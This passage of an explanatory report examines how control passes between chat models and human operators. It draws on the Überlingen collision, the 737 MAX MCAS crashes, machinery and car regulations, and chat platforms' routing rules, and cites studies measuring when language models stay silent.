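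Companies may overestimate how well their systems carry information forward. *「また同じ説明か」* ("The same explanation again?"), an article by TechTarget Japan (2026), reports a survey by Twilio, which sells communications software. Of 351 Japanese consumers, 54% had needed to repeat information they had already given a chatbot. Yet 83% of the 34 Japanese business leaders surveyed believed their own chatbot could recognise returning customers and consult earlier exchanges. The survey gives only a rough idea of the gap, because it included so few leaders and the consumers' answers were not limited to transfers to a person.

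### Letting the model draft

Suggestion mode seems to avoid the takeover problem, since the operator speaks to the user from the start. It can also save time. *Advising Agent for Service-Providing Live-Chat Operators* (2021) describes a program that learned from the chat logs of experienced staff and advised operators who were serving two or three clients at once. The reported reductions in total waiting time ranged from 3% to 31%. The experiments examined the effect on operators but not the clients' view of the service, which was left to later work.

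*Generative AI at Work*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, is the best-known field study of this arrangement. It followed customer-support staff as their company gave them a language model that suggested replies. With the suggestions, staff resolved more problems per hour, and the least experienced gained the most. This is good evidence that suggestions help with ordinary support work. But average performance can rise even if staff do worse in the few conversations where the suggestion is wrong. The beginners who gained most may also be the least able to recognise a bad suggestion.

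*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* notes that the aviation industry and its regulators introduced automated aids largely to reduce human error. But such aids can also cause errors, when people follow a wrong recommendation or overlook a problem because the aid did not point it out. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. In the surgery chat, the nurse might approve a draft that gives the wrong fasting time. He might also approve "Yes, that's fine", which correctly answers the question about coffee, and never think about insulin because the draft does not mention it. The second mistake is harder to catch because nothing in the draft is false.

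Checking drafts also adds work. Bainbridge describes a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operator made the decisions anyway and also had to check the computer. A nurse who works out every answer before reading the draft would be in the same position. If he doesn't work out the answers himself, he goes back to processing information passively.

The nurse may catch a smaller share of errors as the model improves. Suppose one draft in 50 is wrong and he catches half of the errors, so one message in 100 reaches a patient with a mistake. If a better model is wrong only once in 500 drafts, he may grow less watchful and catch only a fifth of the errors. Patients would then receive a mistake in about one message in 625. They would be much safer, but almost all of the improvement would come from the model. The hospital would be wrong to count on the nurse to catch half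 of the remaining errors.

For routine questions, that trade-off may be acceptable. When a mistake could injure someone, the nurse could write his own answer first and have the model check it for omissions. This takes longer than approving a draft, but he has to think about the patient's insulin before he sees the model's response.

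## Whose instruction counts when a person and a machine contradict each other?

A model that checks the nurse's advice before he sends it will sometimes disagree with him. In one kind of emergency, aviation gives the machine's instruction priority over the person's, although many people would say that the person should always win. The case for this rule rests largely on a collision in which a crew received contradictory instructions from a person and a machine.

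### Fifty seconds over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona hit a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructed the events in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

Both aircraft were at about 36,000 feet on crossing paths, and the same controller in Zurich was responsible for them. Both carried TCAS, a system that tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders and works independently of air traffic control. TCAS first warns a crew about traffic. If the danger persists, it issues a spoken command called a resolution advisory (RA), usually to climb or descend. The computers in the two aircraft coordinate, so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

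| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews about traffic |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly |
| 36 | He finishes speaking. At the same moment, TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the command to climb. The pilot in command replies that the controller is guiding them down |
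| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction |
| 22 | TCAS commands the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report a "TCAS descent", but the controller does not hear them |
| 8 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb faster, and the copilot points this out too |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The controller was working alone at two desks while his colleague rested. He had spent much of the previous few minutes trying to telephone another airport about a late arrival. His radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds and did not show TCAS commands. When he saw the Tupolev descending, he thought he had solved the problem and turned back to the late arrival. He had also told the Tupolev's crew to look for the other aircraft on their right, when it was on their left.

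The Tupolev's crew heard both instructions but did not know that the Boeing's TCAS had issued a command to descend. The Boeing's captain could hear the controller talking to the Tupolev, but his TCAS command came during the last second of that message, while his copilot was away from his seat. The BFU thinks the captain probably did not work out what the message meant for him. The two TCAS computers exchanged data about height but had no information about the controller's instruction.

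### Rules that supported either choice

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, had rules for both controllers and pilots, but only the rules for controllers were clear. Once a pilot reported a TCAS manoeuvre, the controller was not to try to change that aircraft's path. ICAO's procedures for pilots preserved their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. ICAO warned against manoeuvring in the opposite direction to a TCAS command, but put the warning in an annex made up mainly of technical specifications.

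The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres contrary to TCAS, but it also ranked the controller's instructions among the most important means of avoiding a collision and described TCAS as an additional aid. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control, which a pilot could take to mean that the controller had priority. The Tupolev's crew had never practised with TCAS in a simulator. The Boeing's pilots had, but their exercises did not include a case where TCAS and a controller contradicted each other.

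The BFU could not determine why the Tupolev's pilot in command followed the controller instead of TCAS. He may have trusted controllers more, doubted that TCAS could overrule one, or not known that the other aircraft would receive a coordinated command. The investigators assume that the crew would have obeyed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first, so they may have followed him because his instruction came seven seconds earlier.

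### Who may instruct the crew, and until when

In October 2002, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to obey TCAS even if a controller contradicts it before, during or after the command. According to OPSGROUP, which publishes information for flight crews, ICAO now requires them to follow the command unless something more dangerous threatens the aircraft, such as terrain or a stall. Combined with the controllers' rules that already existed in 2002, this gives the following procedure:

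1. TCAS issues a command, and the crew follow it immediately.
2. The crew report the manoeuvre to the controller.
3. The controller stops trying to change the aircraft's path, though he may still tell the crew about other traffic. He is no longer responsible for keeping it apart from aircraft that the manoeuvre affects.
4. TCAS announces "clear of conflict". The crew return to the height the controller had assigned and tell him so.
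5. The controller becomes responsible again when he acknowledges that the aircraft is back at its assigned height. He can also take over earlier by giving a new instruction, which the crew must acknowledge.

This is a complete floor protocol if the floor means the right to direct the aircraft's climb or descent. The crew announce the change, TCAS becomes the only source of such directions, and the controller regains the floor through an explicit exchange. Responsibility moves with the floor. The controller can keep talking on the radio throughout, but the protocol restricts what he may tell the crew to do.

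The announcement to the controller is the weakest step. At Überlingen, the Boeing's crew took 23 seconds to report their descent, partly because the controller was using the frequency. When they did report it, both pilots spoke at once, and another aircraft was calling the controller at his other desk. His second instruction to the Tupolev broke no rule, since nobody had told him about the TCAS commands. His first resembled a reply already in progress, because he began it before the TCAS command to climb and finished it as the command sounded.

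The pilots' half of the rule protects against both errors without requiring the controller to know anything. The crew disregard his outdated instruction, much as the server in the hospital chat discards a reply with an old number. The BFU also recommended that ICAO develop automatic transmission of TCAS commands to controllers, so that a busy pilot would not have to find a free frequency to announce them.

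### How often pilots obey

Aircraft can now transmit their TCAS commands to ground stations, so researchers can compare each command with what the aircraft did next. Michalski and Drozdowski made this comparison in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (2022), using a year of radar data from busy European airspace. They could assess 1,032 first commands that lasted at least eight seconds. The table also lists separately the commands to climb or descend, the kind issued at Überlingen. Most of the others were commands to level off.

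| Seconds after the command | All commands: followed | All commands: opposite direction | Climb or descend: followed | Climb or descend: opposite direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 38% | 34% | 24% | 12% |
| 12 | 55% | 17% | 26% | 11% |
| 16 | 58% | 11% | 19% | 14% |

The remaining crews responded too weakly or too strongly. Eight seconds is early to judge them, because the standard allows pilots five seconds to react and a level aircraft then needs about three more to reach the required rate of descent. A pilot could do everything correctly and still narrowly fail.

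The 34% figure also overstates how many crews behaved like the Tupolev's. About nine in ten of the movements in the opposite direction followed a command to level off, and many of those aircraft had probably not finished climbing or descending. That would explain why the share falls so quickly.

For commands to climb or descend, however, the results barely improve with time. Each row includes only commands that lasted that long, and a prompt response can end a conflict early, so the later rows may contain a larger share of poor responses. But FlightGlobal reports that about half of pilots missed the required rate even under the study's more generous method, which allowed for reaction time.

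Pilots report better compliance with TCAS than the radar data show. Eurocontrol's *TCAS RA not followed* summarises a survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, in which crews did not follow 15% of commands and responded to 6% in the opposite direction. The main reason for not following a command was that they could see the other aircraft. Pilots may not count a late or weak response as a failure, which could explain part of the gap. Seeing the other aircraft is a poor reason to ignore TCAS at night. The Tupolev's crew saw the Boeing almost a minute before the collision but could not judge its height or path.

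Some failures come from the wording of a command. Learmount describes an Airbus crew who heard "adjust vertical speed" during a climb and climbed much faster instead of more slowly. Airbus has since developed a function that uses the autopilot and flight director to help crews carry out the commands.

Blajev and Drozdowski estimate in *TCAS RA not followed* that TCAS reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about five, even though pilots don't always follow its instructions. They expect a greater reduction if more pilots comply. A rule that gives the machine priority therefore works only to the extent that people obey it, though in a chat the software can enforce the rule itself.

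### Should the person always win?

At Überlingen, the crew could not have used this principle to decide what to do. The controller and the copilot who twice drew attention to TCAS were both people, and the pilot in command had the authority to choose between them.

The controller's instruction could have worked if the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, because the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. According to simulations that the BFU cites, the TCAS commands would also have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

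A rule that the controller's instruction always takes priority would have prevented this only if the Boeing's captain had refused to descend without the controller's permission. But crews need TCAS most when the controller has overlooked the danger, and a crew who needed permission could not use it then.

The machine was also fallible. Its software could reverse a command only if the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The two aircraft were descending almost level with each other, so TCAS kept commanding the Boeing to descend. Engineers had already developed a modification that would have reversed the commands and avoided the collision if the Boeing's crew had obeyed.

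Four conditions justify giving TCAS priority despite this flaw. The next table shows whether each one holds in the surgery chat and in a furniture shop's chat about a delivery date.

| Condition | TCAS | Shop chat | Surgery chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are only seconds to act | Crews should respond within five seconds | A short delay costs little | A holding message usually buys time, unless the patient is about to inject |
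| The machine has better data | It recalculates every second, while the controller's radar refreshed every 12 | The model may see the order, but the operator can telephone the warehouse | The nurse can ask the anaesthetist, and ask the patient about things she has not typed |
| The task is narrow | It only directs climbs and descents, and announces when the conflict is over | The customer can raise anything | One remark about insulin changes the task |
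| Machines coordinate their instructions | Two aircraft can receive matching commands | Only one customer has to act | Only one patient has to act |

Coordination matters less often than the Überlingen collision might suggest. In Michalski and Drozdowski's data, both aircraft received commands in only 172 of 1,084 encounters. But a pilot cannot tell whether the other crew has received a command, so it is safer to assume that they have. The data condition is essential even in aviation. For example, the Boeing 737 MAX's automatic system acted on readings from a faulty sensor.

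Neither chat meets the conditions as a whole, so the operator should normally have priority. The best argument is that he can find things out. If the model writes that the patient should take her usual dose and the nurse disagrees, he can telephone the anaesthetist before either instruction takes effect. The hospital can also ask him to explain his decision afterwards. The model should be able to object to him privately, but not in front of the patient, because she would then have to decide which of them was right.

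Giving the machine priority makes most sense for a narrow check on a message someone is about to send. Suppose the nurse means to write "4 units" and types "40". A program that compares the number with the patient's prescription could hold the message until he corrects it or a colleague approves it. For this comparison, the program has better data than a nurse relying on memory, and it has to act in the moment before he sends the message. It needs to be able to stop a message, but not to write one to the patient. The check would be harmful if the prescription on file were out of date, so the colleague must be able to overrule it quickly.

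The person who has to act on the instructions needs to know which party has priority. A patient who reads one fasting time from the model and another from the nurse is in much the same position as the Tupolev's crew. She may follow whichever she read first or finds more convenient. The nurse can prevent this by writing, "If the assistant told you anything different, please follow what I tell you."

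## What stops an automated system from starting again after a person takes over?

The nurse can ask the patient to follow his advice over the assistant's, but she will find that harder if the assistant starts writing again an hour later, while he is on the telephone or on his way home. A takeover needs a rule for how it ends. Engineers have written such rules for factory machines and automated cars, and a bad rule in an airliner's flight controls contributed to two crashes. Many chat products let the model resume without anyone deciding that it should.

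### Stop buttons and steering wheels

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) treats ending a stop and starting a machine as separate acts. Once a worker presses an emergency stop, the stop command must last until somebody deliberately releases the device. Releasing it must not restart the machine "but only permit restarting". Somebody must then start the machine on purpose, as after any other stoppage. The machine also must not start unexpectedly when the power or a network connection returns.

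Requiring a separate step to restart the machine protects a worker whose hand is still in it when a colleague releases the stop button. Whoever starts the machine must be able to make sure nobody is in the danger zone, or the machine must be unable to start while somebody is there. If neither is possible, a signal must warn people in time to get out or prevent the start. A hospital could do something similar by showing the nurse the conversation before he hands it back to the model, and by telling the patient when the model is about to write again.

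The regulation makes one exception, which lets a machine in automatic mode restart without anyone's intervention if this creates no hazard. One could argue that a chatbot always runs in automatic mode. The exception might then cover a model that resumes answering questions about parking, but probably not one that rejoins a conversation about insulin.

UN Regulation 157, published by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, covers automated systems that keep a car in its lane and control its speed on motorways. A driver can switch the system off by steering, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. After that, the system "shall become active only upon a deliberate action by the driver". The driver must also be belted in and able to take over, the system must have no relevant fault, and the road must be suitable.

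A stricter rule applies when a driver ignores a request to take over and the car has to stop itself. Reactivation then "shall only be possible after each new engine start/run cycle".

The regulation also says that when the system switches off, the car must not change automatically to another function that keeps steering or controlling the speed, although emergency braking stays available. In a chat, an equivalent rule would stop a platform from switching off one model and then passing the conversation to a second chatbot. It would still allow a narrow safety check, such as one that compares the nurse's dose with the prescription.

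### MCAS and the trim switch

On Boeing's 737 MAX, a pilot's intervention could reset an automated system so that it started again. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. It did this in manual flight, with the flaps retracted, when a sensor showed that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. Pilots could interrupt it with the electric trim switches on the control wheel. But according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *737 RTS Summary* (2022), releasing a trim switch reset MCAS, which pushed the nose down again five seconds later if the sensor still showed too steep an angle.

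The problem with that rule is that pilots also let go of the switch when they have finished correcting the trim, even if the danger isn't over.

Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board. One of its sensors read about 21 degrees too high. According to the *2018 035 PK LQP Final Report* by KNKT, Indonesia's transport accident investigators, the automated system MCAS pushed the nose down for six seconds at 23:25:40 UTC. The captain trimmed the nose back up and released the switch at about 23:25:55, but MCAS started again at 23:26:00. He trimmed the nose up again until about 23:26:12, and MCAS started again at 23:26:17.

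This went on for about six minutes. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigators at the NTSB, reports more than 20 automatic nose-down inputs in that time. The captain had kept the aircraft roughly in trim, mostly by holding the switch for three to nine seconds each time. At 23:30:48 he asked the first officer to take control. The last recorded trim setting was 4.8 units, where a lower number means further nose-down. The first officer trimmed the nose up for three seconds, and the setting was 5.4 when the next automatic input began.

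| Time (UTC) | Automatic nose-down trim | First officer's nose-up trim | Recorded trim setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.5 |
| 23:31:15 | 3 seconds | 5 seconds, in two presses | 3.4 |
| 23:31:27 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 |
| 23:31:43 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3, before he trimmed |
| 23:31:53 | Until the recording ended | None | Not given |

Everyone on board died. KNKT's timeline records the captain's request to hand over control and the reply, "I have control", but no explanation of what the captain had been correcting. A nurse who takes over from another also needs to know what the first nurse has been keeping in check.

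A different crew had flown the same aircraft the day before with the same fault. Their captain moved two cutout switches, which disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor from both the automatic system and the pilots' trim switches. When he moved them back to normal, the problem returned almost at once, so he disconnected the motor again and finished the flight with manual trim. This worked because the motor stayed disconnected until somebody reversed the switches. But the crew's fault report did not mention the cutout switches.

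The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 apparently used the cutout switches too, in March 2019, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim. The data show two brief electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, which is consistent with the switches no longer being in the cutout position. Another automatic nose-down input followed five seconds later, and all 157 people on board died. The cutout had stopped MCAS, but it had also disabled the electric trim that the pilots could have used to reverse what MCAS had done. A takeover button in a hospital should silence the model without locking the nurse out of the booking system the model was using.

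Since Boeing redesigned MCAS, the system activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and it can activate again only after the angle has become low again. The trim switches can no longer reset it. MCAS also ignores its two sensors if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees, and it stops moving the stabiliser while the pilots still have enough control of the aircraft using the column alone.

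After the first crash, the FAA's order relied on pilots to follow a revised procedure. *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) replaced that order and required airlines to install the new software. A contact centre has the same choice between training staff to keep the model out of a conversation and changing the software to do it.

The comparison between MCAS and chat has limits. MCAS acted on false data, whereas a model that resumes may only lack information. Even the redesigned MCAS can activate again without a pilot's permission if the aircraft enters a new steep angle. It is harder to tell whether something new has happened in a chat, because a patient's next message may look like a new question but still concern the insulin that made the nurse step in.

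### Five ways a chat returns to the model

A model can regain the floor by at least five routes.

| Route | What sets it off | What the operator may think |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The user sends nothing for a set time | "This is still my conversation" |
| Release | The operator's software gives up control | "I've finished for now" |
| Closed ticket | The system closes the case | "That's just filing" |
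| No operator available | The operator logs off or removes their name | "I'm taking a break" |
| Hand-back | The operator returns the floor to the model | "The model should continue" |

A hand-back is the only one of the five cases that requires somebody to decide that the model should speak. In the other four, the software uses some other event as the signal for the model to speak, much as MCAS could start again after the pilots released a switch.

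### A takeover that expires over the weekend

Under Meta's rules for Messenger, a conversation becomes idle when the user has sent nothing for 24 hours. The application that controlled it then loses control, and the default application may answer. If a furniture shop has made its model the default, the model may answer even if a person had taken over the conversation.

| Time | What happens | Who may answer |
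|---|---|---|
| Friday, 16:00 | A customer reports that a new table has a cracked leg | The model |
| Friday, 16:05 | An operator takes over, asks the customer to keep the packaging, and promises an answer from the warehouse on Monday | The operator |
| Saturday, 16:00 | The conversation becomes idle | The default application |
| Sunday, 11:00 | The customer asks whether cardboard can go in the recycling | The model |

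The model replies, "Yes, it can," and the customer throws away the box needed for the return. The operator did nothing wrong on Friday, but her reply did not prolong her control because Meta counts idle time from the customer's last message. The ownership token that blocks late replies would not help either, because the model had control of the conversation when it wrote this reply on Sunday.

The operator's application can extend its control for up to seven days, which would have kept it in control past Monday. But someone has to request the extension, and even with the extension, the customer's question on Sunday would have reached an application that nobody was watching.

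The shop could instead make the staff inbox its default application, so that expired conversations go to people. But Meta's routing also treats a new customer's conversation as idle, so new customers would go to staff too. To send new customers to the model and expired takeovers to staff, the shop would need its own software to record which conversations an operator had taken over.

When an Instagram conversation starts from an advertisement, a business can give an application control of it for up to 30 days, according to Meta's *Conversation Routing for Instagram* (2026). Any transfer of control resets the period to one day. An operator who takes over therefore has one day unless her application extends it, though a manager who chose 30 days might expect her to have 30.

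### Releases, closed tickets and absent operators

Meta recommends that an application release a conversation as soon as it has finished, without waiting for control to expire. This is sensible for a marketing bot but riskier for an operator's application, because an operator can finish writing long before the matter is settled. An application can also release a conversation by accident. If a request combines a message with a transfer but omits the type of transfer, Meta releases the conversation by default. The model then becomes eligible to answer the customer's next message, although the customer has seen only an ordinary message from the operator.

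Closing a case can also let the automated system start again. *Bot takeover in Sunshine Conversations*, a guide by the chatbot company Certainly to an older connection with Zendesk's messaging platform, uses "bot takeover" to mean returning a conversation to the bot. Zendesk does this automatically when the ticket closes, which by default happens four days after an operator marks the case as solved. If the nurse marks a case as solved on Monday, the model could therefore start replying again on Friday. He may have meant only that he had answered one question about insulin, but the patient could still have other questions after the operation.

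In other products, the model returns because the operator seems to be missing. *Why is a conversation reassigned to a bot after being transferred*, a support article from the messaging company Atom, explains that a conversation may go back to the bot when an operator's status changes to "away", they disconnect, or they answer too slowly. A chat that arrives outside business hours can also return to the bot so it can send an "away" message.

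Atom describes a bot that transferred chats about training to an employee named Pérez, only for the chats to come back almost immediately. The bot's script had no ending after the transfer, so the bot carried on when Pérez did not answer at once. The fix was to add an ending and make the bot wait five minutes before it could step in again. That may be enough time for Pérez to type a greeting, but a nurse who has to reach an anaesthetist could easily need longer.

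Atom's rule about disconnecting is the reverse of the one for factory machines. If a nurse's computer loses its connection during a call, he is still dealing with the patient, so a network fault should not put the model back in charge.

### Timers and lasting silence

Products differ in what they do when an operator stops replying. Chatfuel's *How to Stop AI During Active Conversations* describes an optional timeout that returns the conversation to the model after a period of inactivity, such as 30 minutes. The same guide also tells operators that the AI "will not re-engage unless manually reactivated". That is true only if nobody has set the timeout, and an operator who relies on it may not know that a manager has set one.

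360dialog's *Roll out to everyone* warns that Meta Business Agent, the model that Meta offers to businesses on WhatsApp, goes silent in a chat as soon as it hands off, so a business needs enough staff to keep up. If the business switches the agent off and on again, the agent answers only new conversations, and somebody else needs to answer customers whose chats were already open. This limit resembles the rule that a machine must not start by itself when the power returns.

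A timer treats silence as a sign that the operator has left, and this is weak evidence. Suppose that one in ten operators who fall silent has gone home, while the other nine are still working on the problem. Suppose also that this work takes 20 minutes on average, with the same chance of finishing in every minute. After *t* minutes of silence, the share of silent operators who are still working is

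0.9 exp(−*t*/20) / (0.9 exp(−*t*/20) + 0.1)

With a 30-minute timer, the model would start writing while an operator was still on the case 67% of the times the timer ran out. With a one-hour timer, the figure falls to 31%, but users whose operator has left wait twice as long. These numbers are invented. A contact centre could replace them with its own, but it would still have to choose between more interruptions and longer waits.

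Better information about the operator would reduce both. Regulation 157 requires the car to look for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls. The car must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two such signs in the last 30 seconds. Chat software could check whether the nurse is logged in and has the conversation open, and then ask him, "Are you still dealing with this?" If he is on the phone, he can press "yes" without interrupting the call.

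### When the operator has gone

A model that can never resume creates the opposite danger. Suppose the nurse goes off shift before the anaesthetist calls back, and at ten in the evening the patient asks whether to inject. If the software keeps the model silent and nobody else is watching, the patient gets no answer. She may wait, because the last message promised her one, or she may guess. 360dialog similarly warns that customers handed off by Meta's agent get no reply unless the business has set up a way for people to answer before launch.

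Under the rules for cars, when an automated system signals the driver to take over, it keeps driving while it waits and must make the request more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, then after at least ten seconds the car begins to slow to a stop with its hazard lights on, rather than continuing the journey or switching off.

The equivalent in a chat is a short, fixed message that makes the situation safer without answering the question. The surgery patient could be sent "No nurse is reading this chat at the moment. For questions about your insulin, please call the ward now." The message should include the ward's number, and somebody has to answer when the patient calls.

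| Remedy | What it gives the user | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Holding notice | The truth about who is there, and another way to get help | It doesn't answer the question |
| Second operator | An answer from a person | Nobody else may be on duty, and a newcomer has to catch up |
| Resumption after an operator confirms | Quick answers once somebody has checked that the matter is settled | If no operator responds, nothing happens |
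| Resumption after the user confirms | A choice between waiting and asking the model | The user may not know why the operator stepped in |
| Resumption by timer | An answer without any staff | The model may contradict advice it has never seen |

The hospital should probably alert the nurse first, then a colleague, and send the notice if neither responds within a few minutes. The model should resume only after one of them confirms that it can. Asking the patient to confirm is a weaker safeguard, because she would be agreeing to more advice from a model that had already overlooked her insulin. A furniture shop can be more relaxed. If a customer asks about opening hours while waiting for news of a cracked table leg, the shop loses little by letting the model answer only that question.

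Meta's agent can send an unprompted message only while it controls the conversation, so a notice sent after a takeover has to come from the business's own software. The agent's handoff message is also fixed and can't change with the customer's language. A hospital whose patients speak several languages would need to write its own notices and should test whether patients understand them.

### What the model knows when it returns

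Chatfuel tells operators that when they hand a conversation back, the AI continues from where they left off. 360dialog says that Meta's agent loses the earlier context of the conversation when it regains control, and advises businesses to supply that context again.

If the patient writes, "So the same as usual tonight?", she reasonably assumes that the assistant has read the last hour of messages. Without them, the model cannot determine that "the same" refers to insulin or that the nurse has told her to change the dose. Giving the model the full transcript helps, but the transcript does not include the nurse's telephone calls.

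The nurse should therefore hand the conversation back with a short note, just as the model should when it escalates, covering what he decided, what is still open, and which subjects the model must avoid. In this case he might write: "The anaesthetist has changed tonight's insulin dose and I have told the patient by phone. Do not discuss insulin. Send any question about it to the ward." Meta provides a field for this kind of information when one application passes a Messenger conversation to another.

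Some products let an operator hand back a conversation without this step. Certainly's guide describes a coded message that Zendesk hides from the user and treats as a signal to return control to the bot. The guide recommends saving the code as a shortcut, which prevents typing errors but also lets an operator return a conversation with one click and no explanation. The software could prompt the nurse for the note first, then show him the model's first new message before the patient sees it, so that he can check whether the model has understood.

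The software can also limit what the model may do after it returns, as Boeing limited how far MCAS could move the stabiliser. For example, the model might be allowed to give directions to the hospital but not to change the booking the nurse had just corrected. If it then misunderstood his note, it could do less damage.

### Testing whether a takeover lasts

There is much less evidence on resumption in live chat than on MCAS. The documentation from Meta, 360dialog, Chatfuel, Certainly and Atom explains how products should behave, and Atom also provides one support case. None of these sources includes data on how often a model resumed while an operator still needed control of the conversation, how often users waited for an operator who had left, or which safeguard worked best. Claims that one design is safer, including the preference here for confirmation over timers, therefore rest on reasoning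 and on comparisons with other machines.

A contact centre could test whether the model should resume on a 30-minute timer or after confirmation. It could randomly assign conversations that an operator has taken over to one of these rules, then count the model's messages that an operator had to correct and the users' questions that nobody answered within, say, ten minutes. Counting only the corrections would favour a model that never resumes. A hospital should run such a trial with simulated patients first.

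Any business can check its own set-up more simply. According to 360dialog, a company can restrict Meta's agent to an approved list of up to 20 test contacts before opening it to everyone. Staff can take over a test conversation, then log off, close the ticket or leave the chat alone, and see what answers the next message. The test has to run longer than the longest timer, so if a system returns conversations to the AI four days after a case is solved, the test must last more than four days after that point.

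The test conditions also matter. Boeing moved the stabiliser in a simulator to test how pilots would respond to MCAS, but did not reproduce the other alerts a faulty sensor would set off. The NTSB found that crews in the real emergencies did not respond as Boeing had assumed. A single test chat with an attentive employee could mislead a hospital in the same way. The test should include nurses who have several conversations open, a telephone ringing and a shift about to end.

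## Does a language model stay silent when a person has taken over?

A hospital could leave the model connected after a takeover and tell it to keep quiet. This is easy to set up and lets the nurse ask the model for help at any time. But the patient's safety then depends on the model's behaviour, and chat models are bad at keeping quiet unless they have been trained to.

### Why silence needs a special arrangement

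Developers train chat models to write the best possible reply to whatever they receive. Nama, Mendi and colleagues (2026) point out in *When2Speak* that this training assumes a reply is always warranted. The surrounding software usually works on the same assumption. It sends the model the conversation so far, and the model has to return something. If the software passes on the nurse's message about the anaesthetist, the model has to respond, whereas a colleague would just listen. Even "I'll stay quiet now" would reach the patient as another message.

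Developers can get around this in three ways. They can train the model to produce a special symbol that means silence, which the software then discards. They can have a separate program decide after each message whether to call the model. Or they can have the software stop calling the model while the nurse is in control and block any reply already on its way.

*DiscussLLM* (Patel, Melvin and colleagues, 2025) compared the first two using invented group discussions in which an AI assistant had one useful thing to say. With only a prompt, the language model Llama 3 stayed silent on 82% of the turns that called for silence. After training with the special symbol, it stayed silent on 97%. A small separate classifier scored 93%, but it took about a fifth of the time per turn and used far less memory. These figures leave out the turns on which the assistant should have spoken, so a program that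 never spoke would have scored 100%.

### Errors in both directions

Nama and colleagues measured both kinds of error. They used language models to write 16,000 conversations between two to six people and an AI agent, and turned them into about 217,000 examples. Each example shows up to eight of the most recent messages and whether the agent should speak next.

With only a prompt, five of the six models spoke on 26% to 90% of the turns that called for silence, and the sixth never spoke. After training on the examples, all six spoke on 4% to 16% of those turns. But the trained models also stayed silent on many turns when they should have spoken, as the results for a Llama model with eight billion parameters show.

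| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Spoke when it should have been silent | Stayed silent when it should have spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 73% | 13% |
| Trained to choose between two symbols | 4.4% | 52% |
| Then trained further with rewards | 23% | 19% |
| Trained to write the whole reply or stay silent | 0.7% | 77% |

The 4.4% error rate applies to every message, so the risk of an interruption grows as the conversation continues. Suppose the nurse and patient exchange 20 messages after the takeover, and the software shows each one to the model. If the errors are independent, the chance that the model interrupts at least once is 1 − 0.956²⁰, or 59%. With an error rate of 0.7%, the chance is about 13%.

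The prompt in these tests invited the model to contribute whenever it had something valuable to add, so a model clearly told not to write would probably do better. The models tested are also older than the best ones available now. But size alone made little difference. After training, a model with 70 billion parameters did barely better than the one with eight billion. The answers counted as correct came from the language model that wrote the conversations, so some of the errors may only be disagreements about tact.

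The further training with rewards made the agent more useful in a group because it missed fewer chances to help. After a nurse takes over, a missed chance does little harm because the nurse is there to answer, but one wrong message from the agent could injure the patient. A hospital should therefore accept far more missed chances than the designer of a group assistant would.

In some designs, whether the agent speaks depends on what it has to contribute. *Beyond What to Say* (2026), a study of agents that play the party game Werewolf, describes a framework in which an agent keeps generating private thoughts during a chat and rates its motivation to express each one. This may suit a game, but in the hospital chat the agent would treat a confident thought about coffee as a reason to speak, when the nurse's takeover should be enough to keep it silent.

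Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats* (November 2025) reported on a public OpenAI pilot that let up to 20 people share a chat with ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote that it had taught the model to decide when to respond and when to stay quiet. It began retiring the feature in July 2026. OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* says the company did this to simplify the product, so the decision is not evidence that the model spoke too often.

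### Voice models that listen while speaking

On a phone call, the model may be mid-sentence when a person takes over. Some voice models, called full-duplex models, can process incoming sound while they speak. They need to distinguish an interruption such as "no, wait" from a sound such as "mm-hm", which only shows that someone is listening.

In *DuplexAct*, Dong, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested ten of these models in live interruptions. The four commercial models, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2.1, always stopped when the user interrupted, but took between 1.6 and 2.4 seconds to do so. At 150 words a minute, a model would say another four to six words in that time, enough for a caller to hear all of "Yes, that's fine." The people in Yang and Heeman's study usually resolved their clashes in under half a second.

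An open model called Moshi stopped faster, in just under a second, and would rank first of the ten if only the time to the first pause were measured. But in 29% of the cases where it stopped, it started speaking again while the user was still talking.

The models usually recognised "mm-hm" and similar feedback, and on average kept talking in 85% to 91% of cases, depending on what the feedback called for. But when they kept talking after feedback that called for a shorter or simpler answer, they shortened or simplified it in only about 5% of cases on average. The commercial models kept talking in only 57% to 73% of cases across the whole range of overlapping speech that should not have stopped them.

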